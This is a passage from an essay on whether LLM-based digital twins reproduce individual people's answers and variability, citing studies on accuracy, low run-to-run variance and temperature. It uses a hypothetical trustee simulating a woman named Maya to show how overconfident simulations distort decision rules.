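A high accuracy score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulation captures what is distinctive about a person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of digital twins with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) recalculated the accuracy of twins from the same project and compared it with that of a much simpler method, which predicted the average answer to each question for everyone. The twins scored 72.7 out of 100, and the simpler method scored 75.6.

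Ahn and colleagues then looked at how each person's answers differed from the average. People in one of their datasets had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let the researchers separate lasting differences from noise. About 61% of the variation lasted and 39% was noise. Most of the lasting variation was specific to individual questions, such as a person's liking for jazz or dislike of cilantro. The twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

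The twins did better than usual on questions about which policies people supported, where they captured roughly a quarter of it. The trustee may do fairly well if Maya's letters discuss the land directly. If they are mostly about her family and her health, the trustee may end up simulating a typical woman of her age and background.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found this pattern on a large scale. They gave two language models 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans and asked the models 15 questions that those people had also answered. The models' answers were closer than the people's own answers to what is typical for someone with that description, but their correlation with the people's answers was below 0.3. A statistical model fitted to other people's answers reached a correlation of 0.44 using the same facts.

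Suchecki and Florès also removed the three facts that mattered most for each question. The variance of the model's answers across 1,000 descriptions fell by about 30%, though one might expect answers to vary more with less information, and the model relied more heavily on the facts that remained. Gaps in the trustee's information about Maya may therefore not show up as disagreement between her runs. If a simulator has no information about whether she loved the woods for the wildlife or for the quiet, it may assume the likelier reason every time.

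### Whether simulations vary as much as people do

The most direct evidence comes from Park and colleagues' repeated simulations of 200 people. The gap between the simulations and the people was even wider for personality measures and economic games than for survey questions.

| Type of question | Same answer from both simulations | Same answer from the person both times |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 95% | 80% |
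| Statements about personality | 91% | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 87% | 53% |

The people changed their answers roughly four times as often as the simulations did. The economic games are the most worrying case because the simulations were consistent but wrong, so a trustee that took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have trusted their answers.

Some of this gap is legitimate, since the people had two weeks to change. But other studies also find little variation between repeated runs. Suchecki and Florès asked one model the same questions three times about each of 1,000 people, and two answers to the same question about the same person were identical 70.5% of the time. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between repeated conversations with the same simulated character made up about 7% of the total variation in scores.

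A percentage of identical answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the real person would repeat an answer, and Suchecki and Florès had only one answer from each person. They report that the variation between repeated simulations was 12% as large as the variation in human answers that the descriptions didn't explain. But most of that variation in human answers may come from differences between people with the same description, which the repeated simulations weren't meant to show.

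A rough comparison with the results of Ahn and colleagues again suggests that simulations vary about a quarter as much as people, though the two studies used different questions and populations. As a share of the total variation in people's answers to a question, the simulations' variation between runs was about 10%, while the noise in people's own answers was about 39% in the other study.

Simulations may vary too little partly because researchers score them by accuracy. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions about 80% of the time. A simulation that varied exactly as the person does would also match the person about 80% of the time, but one that always gave the usual answer would match 89% of the time. Scoring by accuracy therefore favors a simulation that never varies. This is sensible for predicting a single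 answer, but it means the simulator applies the mode rule before the trustee sees any runs.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found this habit in digital twins, which maximized where people often match probabilities. If a light turns green 70% of the time, matching means guessing green about 70% of the time, and maximizing means guessing green every time.

Raising the temperature can make a model's answers more varied, but it works unevenly because it can only spread out probabilities the model already has. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a higher temperature made a model's choices in a business experiment more varied and closer to people's. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), by contrast, a model at temperature 1 gave nearly identical ratings every time, and in some conditions exactly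 identical ones.

*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) shows how much the variety of answers depends on the model. When a group of people say the first word that a cue brings to mind, they give about 38 different words per cue on average. At temperature 2, two language models gave 34 and 28, but the largest model tested gave fewer than 3.

Suppose a simulator gives A a 99% chance, B 0.8% and C 0.2%, although Maya's real shares are 45%, 35% and 20%. Raising the temperature to about 11 would bring A down to 45%, but B and C would then get 29% and 26% instead of 35% and 20%. This calculation also assumes that the simulated Maya names her plan in one word. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the model began to produce nonsense above a temperature of 1.8, so a trustee could hardly get a year of coherent thought from a simulator at 11.

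These simulations all produced fairly short answers to set questions. A simulated year contains many more points at which small accidents could change Maya's conclusions, so her runs might differ more than the surveys suggest. They could also differ less, if the model keeps reaching the same typical conclusion.

### What too little variation does to each rule

Suppose that the real Maya's deliberations would split 45%, 35% and 20%, but the simulator exaggerates her most common verdict, giving a split of 92%, 8% and 0%. Each run's scores are the same as in the original table. Two real deliberations would disagree 63.5% of the time, and two simulated ones only 15%. The simulated deliberations would disagree a bit less than a quarter as often as the real ones, close to the ratio Park and colleagues found for survey questions.

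| Rule | Runs split 45, 35 and 20 | Runs split 92, 8 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | A | A |
| Sampling | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | A 92%, B 8% |
| Averaging | C, with 7.15 against 4.5 for A | A, with 9.2 against 6.1 for C |
| Pairwise majority | C | A |
| Two thresholds | Leave the matter open | Make A permanent |

Only the mode rule gives the same result, because overstating how often the most common verdict occurs doesn't change which verdict is most common. It would still fail if the simulator overstated the wrong one. The sampling rule no longer gives each outcome the chance it would have had if Maya had reflected herself, which was the rule's main attraction.

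The averaging rule depends on how common each kind of evaluation is, so its decision can change even when every score is accurate. If the simulator sharpens Maya's shares, as a falling b does, C stops winning once A's share of the runs passes about 65%. The compromise looked good only because the trustee could see that Maya might reach a different conclusion.

The most harmful change is in the result of the rule meant to be cautious. The trustee was going to make a plan permanent only if at least 90% of the runs chose it, and now 92% choose A. Only 8% score it at zero, too few for a veto. The trustee would sign the woods over forever, even though more than half of Maya's real deliberations would have ranked that plan last. Someone who believes reflection has one answer could make a similar mistake by taking the near-agreement as a sign that the deliberation was almost finished.

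The trustee could try to restore the missing variation by rewording the instructions, changing the order in which Maya reads her letters, or using several different models. These changes would probably make the runs differ more, but enough rewording could produce almost any amount of disagreement, and the trustee wouldn't know when to stop.

Training can also make a model's predictions more varied without making them more accurate for each person. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had trained further on people's earlier answers. The training raised the spread of its predictions across people from 63% to 93% of the real spread, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from the average.

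Another option is to get the odds directly. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* reads a model's probability for each option from a single run, which gives nearly the same average as 1,000 runs at temperature 1 with much less random error. This saves computing power, but an overconfident model will give overconfident probabilities. The trustee could also ask the simulator to estimate how often Maya would reach each verdict. Ahn and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models described the range of people's answers more accurately than they reproduced it.

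Any of these corrections needs to be checked, ideally against Maya's own record. Perhaps a scout troop asked to camp in the woods every spring for ten years, and she agreed six times. If all 100 simulated runs for each year give a yes, the trustee knows that the runs vary too little, at least on questions like this one. If the runs match her answer in every year, her answers may have depended on something in the record, such as how wet the ground was, and there may have been little randomness to reproduce. The people for whom this check matters most may also be the hardest to simulate, since Keswani and colleagues found that models were less accurate at predicting the kidney choices of participants whose answers were less stable.
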